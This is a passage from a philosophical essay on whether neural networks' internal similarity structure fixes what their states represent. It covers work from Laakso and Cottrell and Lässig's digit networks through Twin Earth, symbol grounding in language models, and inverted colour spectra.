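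Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87, and networks that used different versions of the light measurements had correlations above 0.8. In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and found that networks with one or two couldn't learn the task. Networks with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another when they shared an encoding. Their correlation with the inputs was only 0.232 for the light measurements and 0.333 for the sequential encoding, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs. Townsend later repeated the experiments from the 2000 paper and got similar results.

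This answers part of the 1992 objection, because we can compare two spaces without knowing what their axes mean, even if they have different numbers of axes. But the claim about different sense organs is weaker than it looks, because three of the encodings of the light measurements were already similar before any training, which surprised Laakso and Cottrell. The decimal and bump encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and networks that used it were less similar to the rest. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, even though all of them had learned the same five categories. Laakso and Cottrell blamed shorter training, which may be right, but the result still shows that networks can sort colours into the same groups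 without arranging them in the same way.

### Are similar brain states similar thoughts?

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. In a neural space, each axis is a neuron and each point is a pattern of firing, whereas in a semantic space, each axis is a property, such as hardness or weight, and each point is a concept. A measure of similarity between patterns of firing therefore does not measure similarity between concepts unless someone shows that the two correspond.

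In Fodor and Lepore's main example, my semantic space has three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. Yours has the same three, plus one for how alive things are, and you believe that rocks are more alive than turtles. We agree about rocks on every axis we share, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that our concepts of a rock are similar. They also see no principled way to decide how many such differences we can ignore. This is a version of what they call the collateral information problem, which *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* connects with people's different histories.

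The example works against Churchland's suggestion that we could fit a smaller space inside a larger one and compare the overlap. It works less well against a correlation of distances, because the extra axis moves your point for rocks away from your point for sand and towards your point for cats, which would lower the correlation. So the method does detect the disagreement, but it doesn't specify how low the correlation can go before we have different concepts.

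Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity is the wrong relation for a theory of meaning. A dying man in a coma is in a state similar to death, but "he is dead" is false of him. And if a woman wants a diamond, saying that she wants something similar to one doesn't explain what she buys, since a good imitation is similar too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace sameness of meaning with similarity everywhere, but it matters less to a researcher who wants to know only whether two networks organize colours alike.

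Their complaint that nobody has connected neural similarity with content is harder to answer. If a network trained on wines happened to arrange five kinds of wine exactly as a colour network arranges five colours, the correlation would be 1, yet nobody would conclude that the wine network represents purple. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by showing both networks the same samples and comparing the points sample by sample. The inputs therefore determine from the start which point in one network goes with which point in the other.

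### What a high correlation can hide

Neuroscientists took up the same basic idea on a much larger scale. They want to compare brains with computer models, but usually can't say which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron in a recording. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) got around this by comparing the pattern of similarities among each system's responses to a set of stimuli, instead of the responses themselves.

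A high correlation between networks' internal distances can be misleading, as Townsend found with networks that recognize faces. He trained 105 networks, with between 5 and 25 hidden units, on eight pictures of each of ten people, and another 105 on a different set of faces. Correlating all the distances gave averages of 0.83 and 0.74. He then averaged each person's pictures into one typical point and correlated only the distances between those points. The average fell to 0.07 in both sets, so how similar two people were in one network was almost unrelated to how similar they were in another.

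The likely explanation is that any accurate network puts pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people further apart. Suppose the distance is always 1 between pictures of the same person, and varies at random between 8 and 10 between pictures of different people. With ten people and eight pictures of each, the distances in two such networks would have a correlation above 0.9, even though the networks agreed only on who was in each picture. The same effect may partly explain the high figures for the colour networks.

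The result depends on the network and the task. Townsend's larger face networks, with 80 hidden units, also gave similar results for the typical faces, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. His colour networks consistently developed an arrangement that matched human judgments of colour. So networks sometimes share a fine-grained structure, but we have to check for it at the level we are interested in.

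Even a real match may not reveal how two systems work. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who use similarity analysis have drawn wrong conclusions about mechanisms, and that this could explain some contradictory findings about vision in primates and artificial networks. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) identify one way this could happen, which is that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. Suppose a network has to report both whether a shape is red and whether it has an even number of corners. If colour has a much larger effect on the activations, distances between them will mostly reflect colour, and another network that can't count corners may seem to match it well.

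### Lässig's shuffled digits

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew which points to compare. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to do without this information. He removed every label and tested whether he could identify what a neuron represents from its relations to other neurons.

His networks recognized handwritten digits. Each had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then two hidden layers of 50 units, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. He made a thousand untrained networks, a thousand with standard training, and a thousand trained with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the hidden units at each step so that the network couldn't depend on any single one.

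The procedure for identifying the output neurons was as follows:

1. List the 50 weights on the connections into each output neuron.
2. Shuffle the ten neurons, so that their order gives nothing away.
3. For each pair of neurons, calculate the cosine similarity of their weights. This is 1 if the two lists are in the same proportions, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The result is a ten-by-ten table.
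4. Make a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose neurons have known digits.
5. Try every order of the ten shuffled neurons, and choose the one that brings their table closest to the reference.

There are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. Lässig tested ten networks of each kind this way. He also trained a separate decoder on 800 networks to name one neuron from the table of similarities, and tested it on 200 others.

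| Training of the digit network | Correct with the reference table | Correct with the learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |

Guessing would give 10%. Lässig suggests that dropout makes digits with shared features have similar weights, which gives each digit a distinctive position. He plotted all 3,628,800 orders of the digits for one dropout network, and the correct order fitted much better than any other. In the corresponding standard network, many wrong orders fitted almost as well as the correct one.

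Lässig also tried using only some of the output neurons. With two, the result was exactly at chance, because two neurons have only one similarity between them and swapping the neurons leaves it unchanged, just as moving the items along the cycle changed nothing. As he added neurons, the results improved steadily relative to chance. The decoder did much worse when it had only one neuron's similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine.

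The method still worked well when the reference came from networks with different hidden layers, such as a single layer of 100 units. This suggests that the pattern comes mainly from the digits and the training procedure, not from the details of the network's architecture.

Lässig then turned to the input neurons, each of which receives one pixel. There are far too many to try every order, so he used only the learned decoder. Its predictions explained about 84% of the variation in the pixels' positions for standard networks and 70% for dropout networks. This reverses the earlier ranking, and he doesn't know why.

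"Position" here means only distance from the centre of the image. The four corner pixels are equally far from the centre, so even with a perfect score, we could not tell which corner a neuron belongs to, or whether a pixel is on the left or the right. Part of the result may also come from the decoder detecting how much the network uses a pixel, which correlates with how central it is. The digits are in the middle of the images and the edges are almost always blank. A blank pixel contributes nothing, so standard training leaves its weights as random as they were at the start.

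### What the reference table supplies

The 100% score comes from only ten networks. A method that worked on three networks in four would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen. The learned decoder, which Lässig tested on many more networks, made mistakes a quarter of the time. The decoder may just be a worse method, so its mistakes don't show that the structure is ambiguous, but they are a reason to want a larger test.

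A more important limitation is that the names of the digits came from outside the table. With only the shuffled table, we can see that one neuron is very similar to a second and unlike a third, but we can't tell that it stands for 4. We learn this only by lining up the table with others whose neurons already have names. Carnap similarly needed to consult a second map with the names on it or inspect the railways themselves.

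The procedure also always returns an answer. Given the table of a network trained on ten kinds of birdsong, the program would still find the order closest to the reference and label the neurons as digits.

Lässig expresses ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. This is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if all ten digits are equally likely, and zero if only one is possible. But he acknowledges that his experiments measured H(I|R, C), where C is the context. We have to know that we are looking at a network, that it classifies digits, and that we want to know which digit each neuron stands for. So the perfect score means that no uncertainty remained once we knew both the representation and this context.

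He thinks this limitation is practical rather than fundamental, because structure can reveal context too. Another decoder could tell whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothes, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. A decoder trained on examples from many more kinds of network might learn to recognize the context of any of them. This research plan is reasonable, but choosing between two known contexts is much easier than recognizing one among everything a network could be about, and each new context would require more labelled examples.

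He also considers the objection that his methods are themselves outside decoders, like the program that turns a file into a picture. He answers that the rules of an image format are arbitrary, whereas his methods discover a pattern that is really in the networks. He is right that this is a discovery, since nobody designed the dropout networks to arrange their weights alike. But this supports the claim that the pattern is real, not that it has a meaning by itself. In an earlier draft, *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, Lässig pointed out that someone with enough pairs of files and pictures could work out an image format, and he didn't think this gave a single file a meaning by itself. The five labelled networks play the same role as those pairs.

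### Matching two structures without labels

With more than a few items, we can't try every order, so researchers use Gromov-Wasserstein matching. It compares two sets of items using only the distances within each set.

Two sets of three points each form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. In the first set, a and b are 3 apart, b and c are 4 apart, and a and c are 5 apart. In the second, x and y are 3 apart, x and z are 4 apart, and y and z are 5 apart. If we pair a with x, b with y and c with z, the distances 3, 4 and 5 line up with 3, 5 and 4. Squaring the differences and adding them gives a mismatch of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If we pair a with y, b with x and c with z, all the distances agree and the mismatch is 0. The other four pairings have mismatches between 2 and 8, so we have found the right pairing without being given any of the pairs.

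For larger sets, the method works like this:

1. Measure all the distances D within the first set and all the distances D′ within the second.
2. Give every item a share of weight to divide among possible partners. An item may give half its share to one partner and half to another, which lets a program improve the matching in small steps.
3. Calculate the total mismatch, Σ (D(i, k) − D′(j, l))² Γ(i, j) Γ(k, l), where Γ(i, j) is the weight that links item i in the first set to item j in the second. The sum runs over all choices of i and k from the first set and j and l from the second.
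4. Adjust the weights to make the mismatch smaller, while keeping each item's total share the same.
5. Start again from other random weights, because the program can get stuck with a matching that no small step improves. Keep the best result.
6. Look at the true labels, if there are any, and count how many items have the right partner.

Newman's trick doesn't work here, because we have to use the distances we measured instead of choosing the relations freely. Even the best matching may therefore be bad, so a good one is informative. But symmetries are still a problem, because a ring like that of the six hues has several equally good matchings.

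### From text to images and colours

In 2020 the psychologists Brett Roads and Bradley Love used the idea behind such matching to explain how children might learn words without a teacher who names each object. They compared systems of concepts drawn from text, images and sounds. A concept such as "dog" has its own pattern of similarities to other concepts, and they found that this pattern tends to recur across systems. They also argued that matching becomes easier as the number of concepts grows, which fits Lässig's result with two to ten neurons. But even if the right pairing scores well, a learner still has to find it among all the wrong ones.

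Genji Kawakita and colleagues used Gromov-Wasserstein matching to compare people's judgments of how similar 93 colours are with judgments of the same colours by two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair the two sets of 93 colours one to one. The similarity judgments of people with typical colour vision matched GPT-4's very well and GPT-3.5's less well.

This is a stricter test than a correlation, as Townsend's faces illustrate. Two sets of judgments can correlate highly just because both put reds with reds and blues with blues, but to find the partner of a particular red, they have to agree about the differences between reds. Simple formulas that place colours by their amounts of red, green and blue also reproduce a good deal of human judgment. A system can therefore have much of this structure without any experience of colour, so the match doesn't show that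 GPT-4 has anything like colour vision.

Text models provide a further test. Many of them turn a passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space. Each model has its own space, so one model can't use another's embeddings. Rishi Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could translate between such spaces without any passage that both models had embedded. Their program learned to produce translations that resembled the other model's embeddings and could be translated back into the originals. A thief who steals a database of embeddings may therefore be able to learn what the texts were about, even without access to the model that made them.

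Also in 2025, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to match images with words "blindly", using only the distances among the images in a vision model and among the words in a language model. They succeeded for many sets of items. But they developed a way to choose sets for which a match was likely, so we can't infer from their successes how often blind matching would work on unselected sets.

In each of these studies, a structure from one source helped to identify the items in another, which is more than strict sceptics about structure would have predicted. But the two structures in each match were already related to the same subject. People and GPT-4 judged the same colours, and the two text models had both learned from human writing. The method can show which items in one structure correspond to which in the other, but it gives the items in one meaning only if those in the other already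 have it.

### Do large models converge?

If structures from such different sources match, they may all be approaching one structure. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that images and texts are both products of one world, and that as models become larger and learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing that world are good enough for all those tasks. Their main evidence was that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

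To measure similarity, they list an item's nearest neighbours in each of two models and count how many appear in both lists. Lässig applied the same measure to his digit networks and found that the kinds of training that produced more similar neighbours also produced neurons that were easier to identify. He suggests that the measure could be a less demanding substitute for decoding in large models. This evidence is promising but limited, since he compared only a few kinds of training.

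The translations between text models and the blind matching of images fit the hypothesis, but they don't establish its explanation for why models converge. Large models learn from much the same material, and networks whose data or tasks overlap more tend to become more similar. Models might therefore converge because they learn from the same internet data, rather than because only one good representation of the world exists. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare capable models with very different training data.

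Lässig's results also count against a simple version of the hypothesis. His standard and dropout networks had the same design, learned from the same images and recognized digits almost equally well, yet the dropout networks shared a consistent structure and the standard ones mostly did not. Networks can therefore perform well on the same task without sharing a structure. Huh and colleagues could reply that they expect convergence only in networks that must perform many tasks, and a digit classifier performs only one. That reply is fair, but it means small networks can't confirm the hypothesis either.

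The measures are another source of doubt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks represent simple features most strongly. If so, models may appear to converge because they share the simple features, even though they differ in the complex ones that distinguish a capable model from a weak one. In neuroscience, *A critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience* (2026) makes the related point that before we call two neural systems functionally similar, we should examine how their neurons are organized internally as well as their overall states.

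### Does the network use the pattern?

If a future decoder could identify every neuron in any network, its success would show that an observer can recover what the neurons stand for, but not that the network's internal relations *make* them stand for it. A scientist can tell from a tree's rings which summers were dry, because dry summers leave narrow rings. Nobody concludes that the rings represent the weather to the tree, which does nothing with that information.

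Shea's test of whether later processing depends on a relation helps to separate the two claims. When one of Lässig's networks receives an image of a 4, each output neuron adds up its own weighted inputs, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron is most active. No part of the network compares one neuron's weights with another's. The cosine similarities that Lässig calculated are properties of the network, but its processing doesn't depend on them.

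The standard networks are further evidence for this point. An observer can identify only about 38% of their output neurons from the similarities, yet these networks recognize digits as well as the dropout networks do. Nobody would say that most of their output neurons stand for nothing, or that a neuron that activates for images of a 4 is only slightly about 4s. If their neurons have definite content, it must come from something other than this pattern of similarities.

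Lässig could accept this, because his main interest is conscious experience, and he claims only that unambiguous structure is necessary for it. In the earlier draft, he allowed that a state might have clear content for an outside observer without that content appearing to the system itself. He also worried there about relying on connections, because it seems strange for a connection that plays no part in a network's current activity to determine what the network currently represents. He preferred relations among the neurons' current activities, which his experiments did not measure.

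Churchland also ended up relying on more than geometry. According to Fodor and Lepore, he came to explain the content of a space's axes by causal relations between representations and the world. They ask why he applied this explanation only to the axes. If a causal connection with red things can make one state stand for red, a causal connection with dogs might make another stand for dogs, wherever it lies in the space.

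## Does content also need links to the outside world?

If a causal connection with dogs can make a state stand for dogs, the state's content depends partly on things outside the system. Philosophers call content wide if it depends on the system's surroundings or history, and narrow if it depends only on what is inside the system. Perfect duplicates must therefore have the same narrow content, but their wide content can differ. On the view that a state gets its content from its relations to other internal states, content is narrow.

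### Twin Earth

In 1975, Putnam gave the best-known argument for wide content. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there also call their liquid "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart.

Suppose a man on Earth, Oscar, had a perfect duplicate on Twin Earth that year. (Bodies contain water, so the two men could not be exact duplicates, but the example also works with a substance that isn't in their bodies.) Putnam thought that Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his duplicate's to XYZ. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, though he had no way of finding out.

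The two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, so if Putnam is right, internal structure doesn't fix reference. The hidden natures that Russellian monists believe in wouldn't fix it either, because perfect duplicates share those too.

In his 1979 argument, Burge varies only how other people use a word. A patient with arthritis tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. In an imaginary community where "arthritis" also covers pains in the thigh, a duplicate of the patient could say the same words and be right.

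The main reply is that reference is wide but content also has a narrow component. Oscar and his duplicate both go to the well when they are thirsty, and it would be odd to explain this in two different ways. In 1987 Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from a thinker's surroundings to a referent. If f is the narrow content that Oscar and his duplicate share, then f(Earth) = H₂O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ. Similarly, two people on the phone who both say "It's raining here" follow the same rule for "here" but talk about different places.

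This reply is plausible, but it gives narrow content a smaller role than we might want, because f isn't about either liquid until we specify a planet. It is also hard to put f into words. The description "the clear liquid in the lakes" fails because Oscar's word "lakes" refers to lakes on Earth and his duplicate's refers to lakes on Twin Earth.

### Two links for eight states

Even if internal structure doesn't fix reference on its own, adding a few outside links may be enough to fix it. Suppose an animal has eight internal states that form an equally spaced ring and stand for the eight main compass directions. We want to know which state stands for which direction.

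| What we know | Pairings left |
|---|---|
| There are eight states and eight directions | 40,320 |
| Neighbouring states stand for neighbouring directions | 16 |
| State 1 stands for north | 2 |
| State 2 stands for northeast | 1 |

The first figure is 8!, the number of ways to pair eight things with eight others. The 16 correspond to the symmetries of the ring, since we can turn it to eight positions, and to eight more after flipping it over. Once state 1 stands for north, we can only leave the ring as it is or flip it so that east and west change places, and fixing state 2 as well rules out the flip.

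The choice of second link matters. State 5 is opposite state 1, so it stands for south in both of the remaining pairings, and linking it to south would not tell us which pairing is right. Linking any of the other six states to its direction would settle the question. Without the ring, we would have needed seven links, and the eighth state would get the direction left over.

But two links are enough only because we assumed that nearness among the states corresponds to nearness among the directions. If we allow any relation among the directions instead, then after fixing states 1 and 2 we can pair the other six states with the other six directions in 720 ways. For each pairing, Newman's method gives a relation among the directions that matches nearness among the states. If we also drop the assumption that all eight states stand for directions, the other six could stand for any six objects,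 such as planets.

Something therefore has to restrict the relations before links to the outside world can fix the content. Russell's reply to Newman did this by naming a relation that he thought people perceive. In an animal, causes could restrict the relations. If an eighth of a turn clockwise always moves the activity one place along the ring, we have a reason to match the ring with directions and not planets. We also know which way round the directions go, so linking one place to its direction would tell us what the other places represent.

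### The thing in your suitcase

We can also think about things that we have no direct link to. I can wonder what is in your suitcase without having seen the contents or having an inner state that resembles them. Suppose it's a trombone and I guess that it's an umbrella. My inner state resembles an umbrella much more than a trombone, yet my guess is about the trombone, which is why it's wrong. If you replace the trombone with a pair of boots while I'm out of the room, my next guess will be about the boots, although nothing in me has changed.

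So resemblance can't be all there is to reference. The little I know about the trombone, for instance that it's a solid object smaller than the suitcase, is equally true of the contents of many other suitcases, so a defender of resemblance can't use it to explain how I refer to the trombone. I pick out the trombone with the description "the thing in your suitcase", much as Carnap, in his example, picked out Mont Blanc as the highest mountain in the Alps. The description works only if I can already think about your suitcase, and I can do that because I have seen it.

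The example also counts against a simple causal theory. I can think about the trombone and about tomorrow's dinner, though neither has had any effect on me. We can refer to such things through their relations to something we do have a link to. Anyone who thinks content needs outside links therefore has to allow that some of them are very indirect, which matters a great deal for language models.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

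A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Many current models also learn from images, but philosophers usually discuss models that have learned only from text, because these have had no contact with the things people write about.

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up a string of characters but would find only more characters. Harnad called the difficulty of escaping this circle the symbol grounding problem.

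Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the modern version in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and that a model trained only on text doesn't know what its words refer to either.

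Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away, for example if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they change the story to one in which the islander may never notice the imitation. This counts against the prediction but leaves the main question open, because a perfect imitation of a conversation about coconuts might still not be about coconuts.

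Researchers disagreed about the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning requires reference. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but we understand both. Their best example is "postage stamp". We could recognize a stamp made of glass, a stamp too small to see, or one that exists only online, so we can't have learned the concept from a list of stamps. Each counts as a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, a word gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its relations to other concepts, and reference is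 an optional part of that role.

They think a model can learn these roles from text because human concepts shaped the text, just as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produces them. The octopus would lack some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but people lack parts of many roles too, and the word "water" had meaning before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

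Piantadosi and Hill are right that a concept can be useful and rich without a link to each thing it applies to, but this is harder to defend for all concepts taken together. We can explain "stamp" with "letter" and "pay", but if every concept gets its meaning only from the others, we face the same problem as with Harnad's dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, so something has to connect ours to this world in particular. Piantadosi and Hill could accept such a connection for words like "water", since they say that reference matters for some concepts. They would then be defending a large narrow component of content rather than a complete theory of it.

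### Colours learned from text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used colours to test how much of the world's structure a model can learn from text. They used 330 colour samples, each of which 51 English speakers had named with a single word. The speakers had used 122 different words, and Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common for their comparisons.

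They placed the samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The position of "green", for example, was the average position of the samples people had called green. They then took each word's internal activations from language models trained only on text, including BERT and ELECTRA. They put every colour word into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", so that differences between sentences wouldn't affect the result.

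Abdou and colleagues first compared the similarities among colour words in each model with the similarities among the colours. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank the pairs identically by similarity and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In the best layer, τ was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. When they shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant.

So text contains some information about how colours are arranged, but a τ of 0.24 is low. An older method called fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored a similar 0.23. The agreement came mainly from broad groups of colours. Both BERT and CIELAB put violet near purple and far from olive, for instance, but their orderings within a group did not consistently match.

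Their other test produced much higher scores. They fitted a linear mapping from the words to CIELAB and checked how well it predicted the positions of samples left out of the fit. After they subtracted the score for shuffled colours, the mapping explained 76% of the variation for BERT, 78% for ELECTRA and 72% for fastText.

These figures overstate how much colour information came from the text, because some of it came from the people who named the samples. Abdou and colleagues represented each sample by averaging the activations for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people had used each name. If 30 people called a sample green and 21 called it blue, the weighted average already indicates that the colour is between the two. A linear mapping could use this information even if each word had a random list of numbers. Shuffling the colours doesn't test for this, because it also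 destroys the information in the names.

The models in this study are small by current standards. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested larger ones, up to GPT-3, using a method much like the anchoring of the ring. They showed a model several colour words with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, and asked for the codes of other colour words. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, GPT-3 did well. It also did well with directions in small worlds drawn in text characters, after seeing examples of only some directions. It could adapt when the experimenters rotated the worlds, which smaller models couldn't do.

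The rotation is important because a model that had only memorized where "north" usually goes would have failed. The colour result is weaker evidence, since many web pages list colour names with their codes, and GPT-3 may have learned some of the pairs there. In both tests, the examples linked words to other text, so the tests show that a few links can extend to a whole structure, but not that the links reach anything outside language. GPT-4's judgments of 93 colours matched people's closely enough to pair up individual colours, but they don't show a link to anything outside language either.

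### Can structure find its own referents?

Anders Søgaard, who also worked on the 2021 colour study, thinks a machine can probably learn what words refer to from text alone. He imagines a radio that receives talk programmes and has a one-pixel camera. The radio learns an arrangement of colour words based on which ones occur in similar contexts, and this arrangement nearly matches that of the colours in its camera. It can then match the words to the colours without being told any of the pairings, unless the colours are spaced so evenly that several pairings fit equally well.

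As evidence that such matches exist, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by Jiaang Li, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who compared 12 language models with 14 models trained only on images. The larger the models, the more similar their spaces tended to be. In another experiment, Søgaard fitted a mapping from images to words using some known image-word pairs. For about two thirds of the other images, the right word was then among the nearest 100 of 79,059. This is far better than chance, but the mapping could not have been fitted without the known pairs.

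The work on text and image models has shown that matching without known pairs is sometimes possible. That counts against Bender and Koller's view that text can't help a learner to connect words with things. But Søgaard's radio has a camera whose states are caused by colours, and it connects its words to colours by matching the words with those states. Without the camera, its words would be well organized but it would have nothing to match them with. Structure can therefore greatly reduce the number of outside links a learner needs, but in this example it doesn't replace them.

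Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite Newman in denying that a structural match is enough for reference, but they mention one possible exception. A word such as "and" doesn't refer to anything, so its whole meaning may come from its role in reasoning. If so, it could have exactly the same meaning for a language model as it does for us.

### Referring through other people's words

If a model needs outside links, it might get them from the people who wrote its text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a network's internal states are about anything outside language. They call this the vector grounding problem because networks compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols. They distinguish five things people call grounding: connecting a word to the world, to sensations, to other words, to what another speaker means, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to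 the world solves the problem, because the others connect one representation with another.

One thought experiment is meant to show that sensations aren't enough for reference. Implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict these recordings. The network has an enormous amount of information about how sights, sounds and movements go together, but like a language model, it only predicts records that people have left. So adding pictures to a model's training doesn't by itself guarantee reference.

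The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for reference. A state must carry information about something in the world through some causal relation, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. These conditions combine the causal and historical theories of content that philosophers developed for frogs and other animals.

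Language models might meet the causal condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned about it from others, some of whom have handled it. The text a model learns from comes from the same chain of people. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They argue that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community in which his name has a history of use, and that language models may inherit reference from that community.

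Burge's patient gives this argument some support, since what he means by a word also depends on how other people use it. But a parrot that repeats "Peano" doesn't refer to anyone. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who helped develop this account of names, required a speaker to intend to use a name the way the person she learned it from did. It is unclear whether a language model has such intentions, so more is needed to explain how it could belong to the chain.

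Coelho Mollo and Millière's historical condition offers one that doesn't mention intentions. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people rank its answers, often partly by how truthful they are, and train the model further to give answers people would rank highly. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, it has the function of carrying information about uranium. The state can misrepresent uranium when the model gives a false answer.

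They suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces, because this is the best way to predict the next move. Conversely, a language model attached to a robot gains no new referents if its own states never change in response to what the robot does.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only the connection to the world matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that people can reward only answers they *believe* are true, so if they all share a false belief, training favours it. We could then say the model's states have the function of matching either the world or what the judges think, just as we could say a frog's cells detect either bugs or small dark moving dots. Another difficulty is that people judge whole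 answers, so their approval doesn't settle which of the model's many internal states stands for uranium. We still need causal tests and internal structure to find it.

The analogy with uranium is also limited, because someone who has only read about uranium has still handled other metals and seen other rocks, whereas a model trained on text has had no direct contact with anything. In a blog post on the final version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the biological case. They also concede that a model's contents might not match human concepts at all, because its training is so unlike our lives. If that is right, outside links could give a model's "uranium" state some content without guaranteeing that it means what we mean by "uranium".

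Language models make it easy to imagine Putnam's duplicates. Suppose that everything people on Earth and Twin Earth wrote before 1750 is identical. Engineers on both planets train the same network on these texts, from the same starting weights, and end up with identical trained weights. If models inherit reference from writers, "water" refers to H₂O when one network produces it and to XYZ when the other does, although nobody could discover this by examining the networks. If all content is narrow, the networks have the same content, but that content doesn't determine whether "This glass contains water" is true of a glass of H₂O. We need to know which planet a network comes from to judge whether what it writes is true, but not to predict what it will write next.

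## Are experiences fixed by their relations to one another?

Whether "water" refers to H₂O may depend on which planet the speaker comes from. What it is like to see red seems more private. I can show you a tomato and tell you it's red, but I can't show you how it looks to me.

In 1932 Schlick, who had extended Hilbert's method of definition, gave three lectures in London under the title "Form and Content". He argued that people can communicate only the form of their experiences, meaning how they are ordered. I can tell you that orange lies between red and yellow, or that navy is darker than sky blue, and someone born blind could learn this from me. According to Schlick, nobody can put into words the content that has this order.

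In an essay of the same year, Schlick went further, claiming that it makes no sense to ask whether two people's reds have the same quality, because no observation could settle the question. Carnap had said much the same in the *Aufbau*. But this doesn't follow from the point about communication, since two people's experiences may still be alike or different even if they can't compare them. Schlick also needed the principle that a statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on it, and few philosophers now accept that principle.

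### Swapping red and green

The inverted spectrum is the oldest way to illustrate the question. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, describes a version that goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. A tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes "red", so they never disagree about the word.

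The difference stays hidden only if more than two colours change places. If only red and green were swapped, then to the second person, green things would look closer to orange than red things would, and we could discover this by asking. A better swap in the ring of six hues exchanges red with green, orange with yellow, and blue with violet, so that neighbouring hues remain neighbours.

The inverted spectrum is therefore a claim about symmetry. If d(x, y) is how different colours x and y look, an undetectable swap σ must satisfy d(σ(x), σ(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours. A perfect ring has many such swaps, but the full range of colours is lopsided. The philosopher C. L. Hardin collected examples of this asymmetry in the 1980s. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and a darkened orange looks like a new colour, brown, while a darkened blue still looks blue.

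The psychologist Stephen Palmer analysed these asymmetries in 1999 and concluded that we could detect a person who saw the rainbow in reverse. He also concluded that three other colour swaps might escape detection, depending on how much weight we give to categories such as brown and pink. In one of the three, red and green trade places while yellow and blue stay the same.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, measured the lopsidedness by taking people's judgments of nine vivid hues, moving every hue along the ring, and calculating how much the table of distances changed relative to its size. The change was 0.26 for the human judgments and at most 0.003 for a standard computer model that places evenly spaced hues on a circle. A program that matched the human judgments without labels paired all nine hues correctly once it had enough attempts. On an artificial, perfectly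 even ring, it kept returning rotated or flipped pairings, and 64 times as many attempts made almost no difference.

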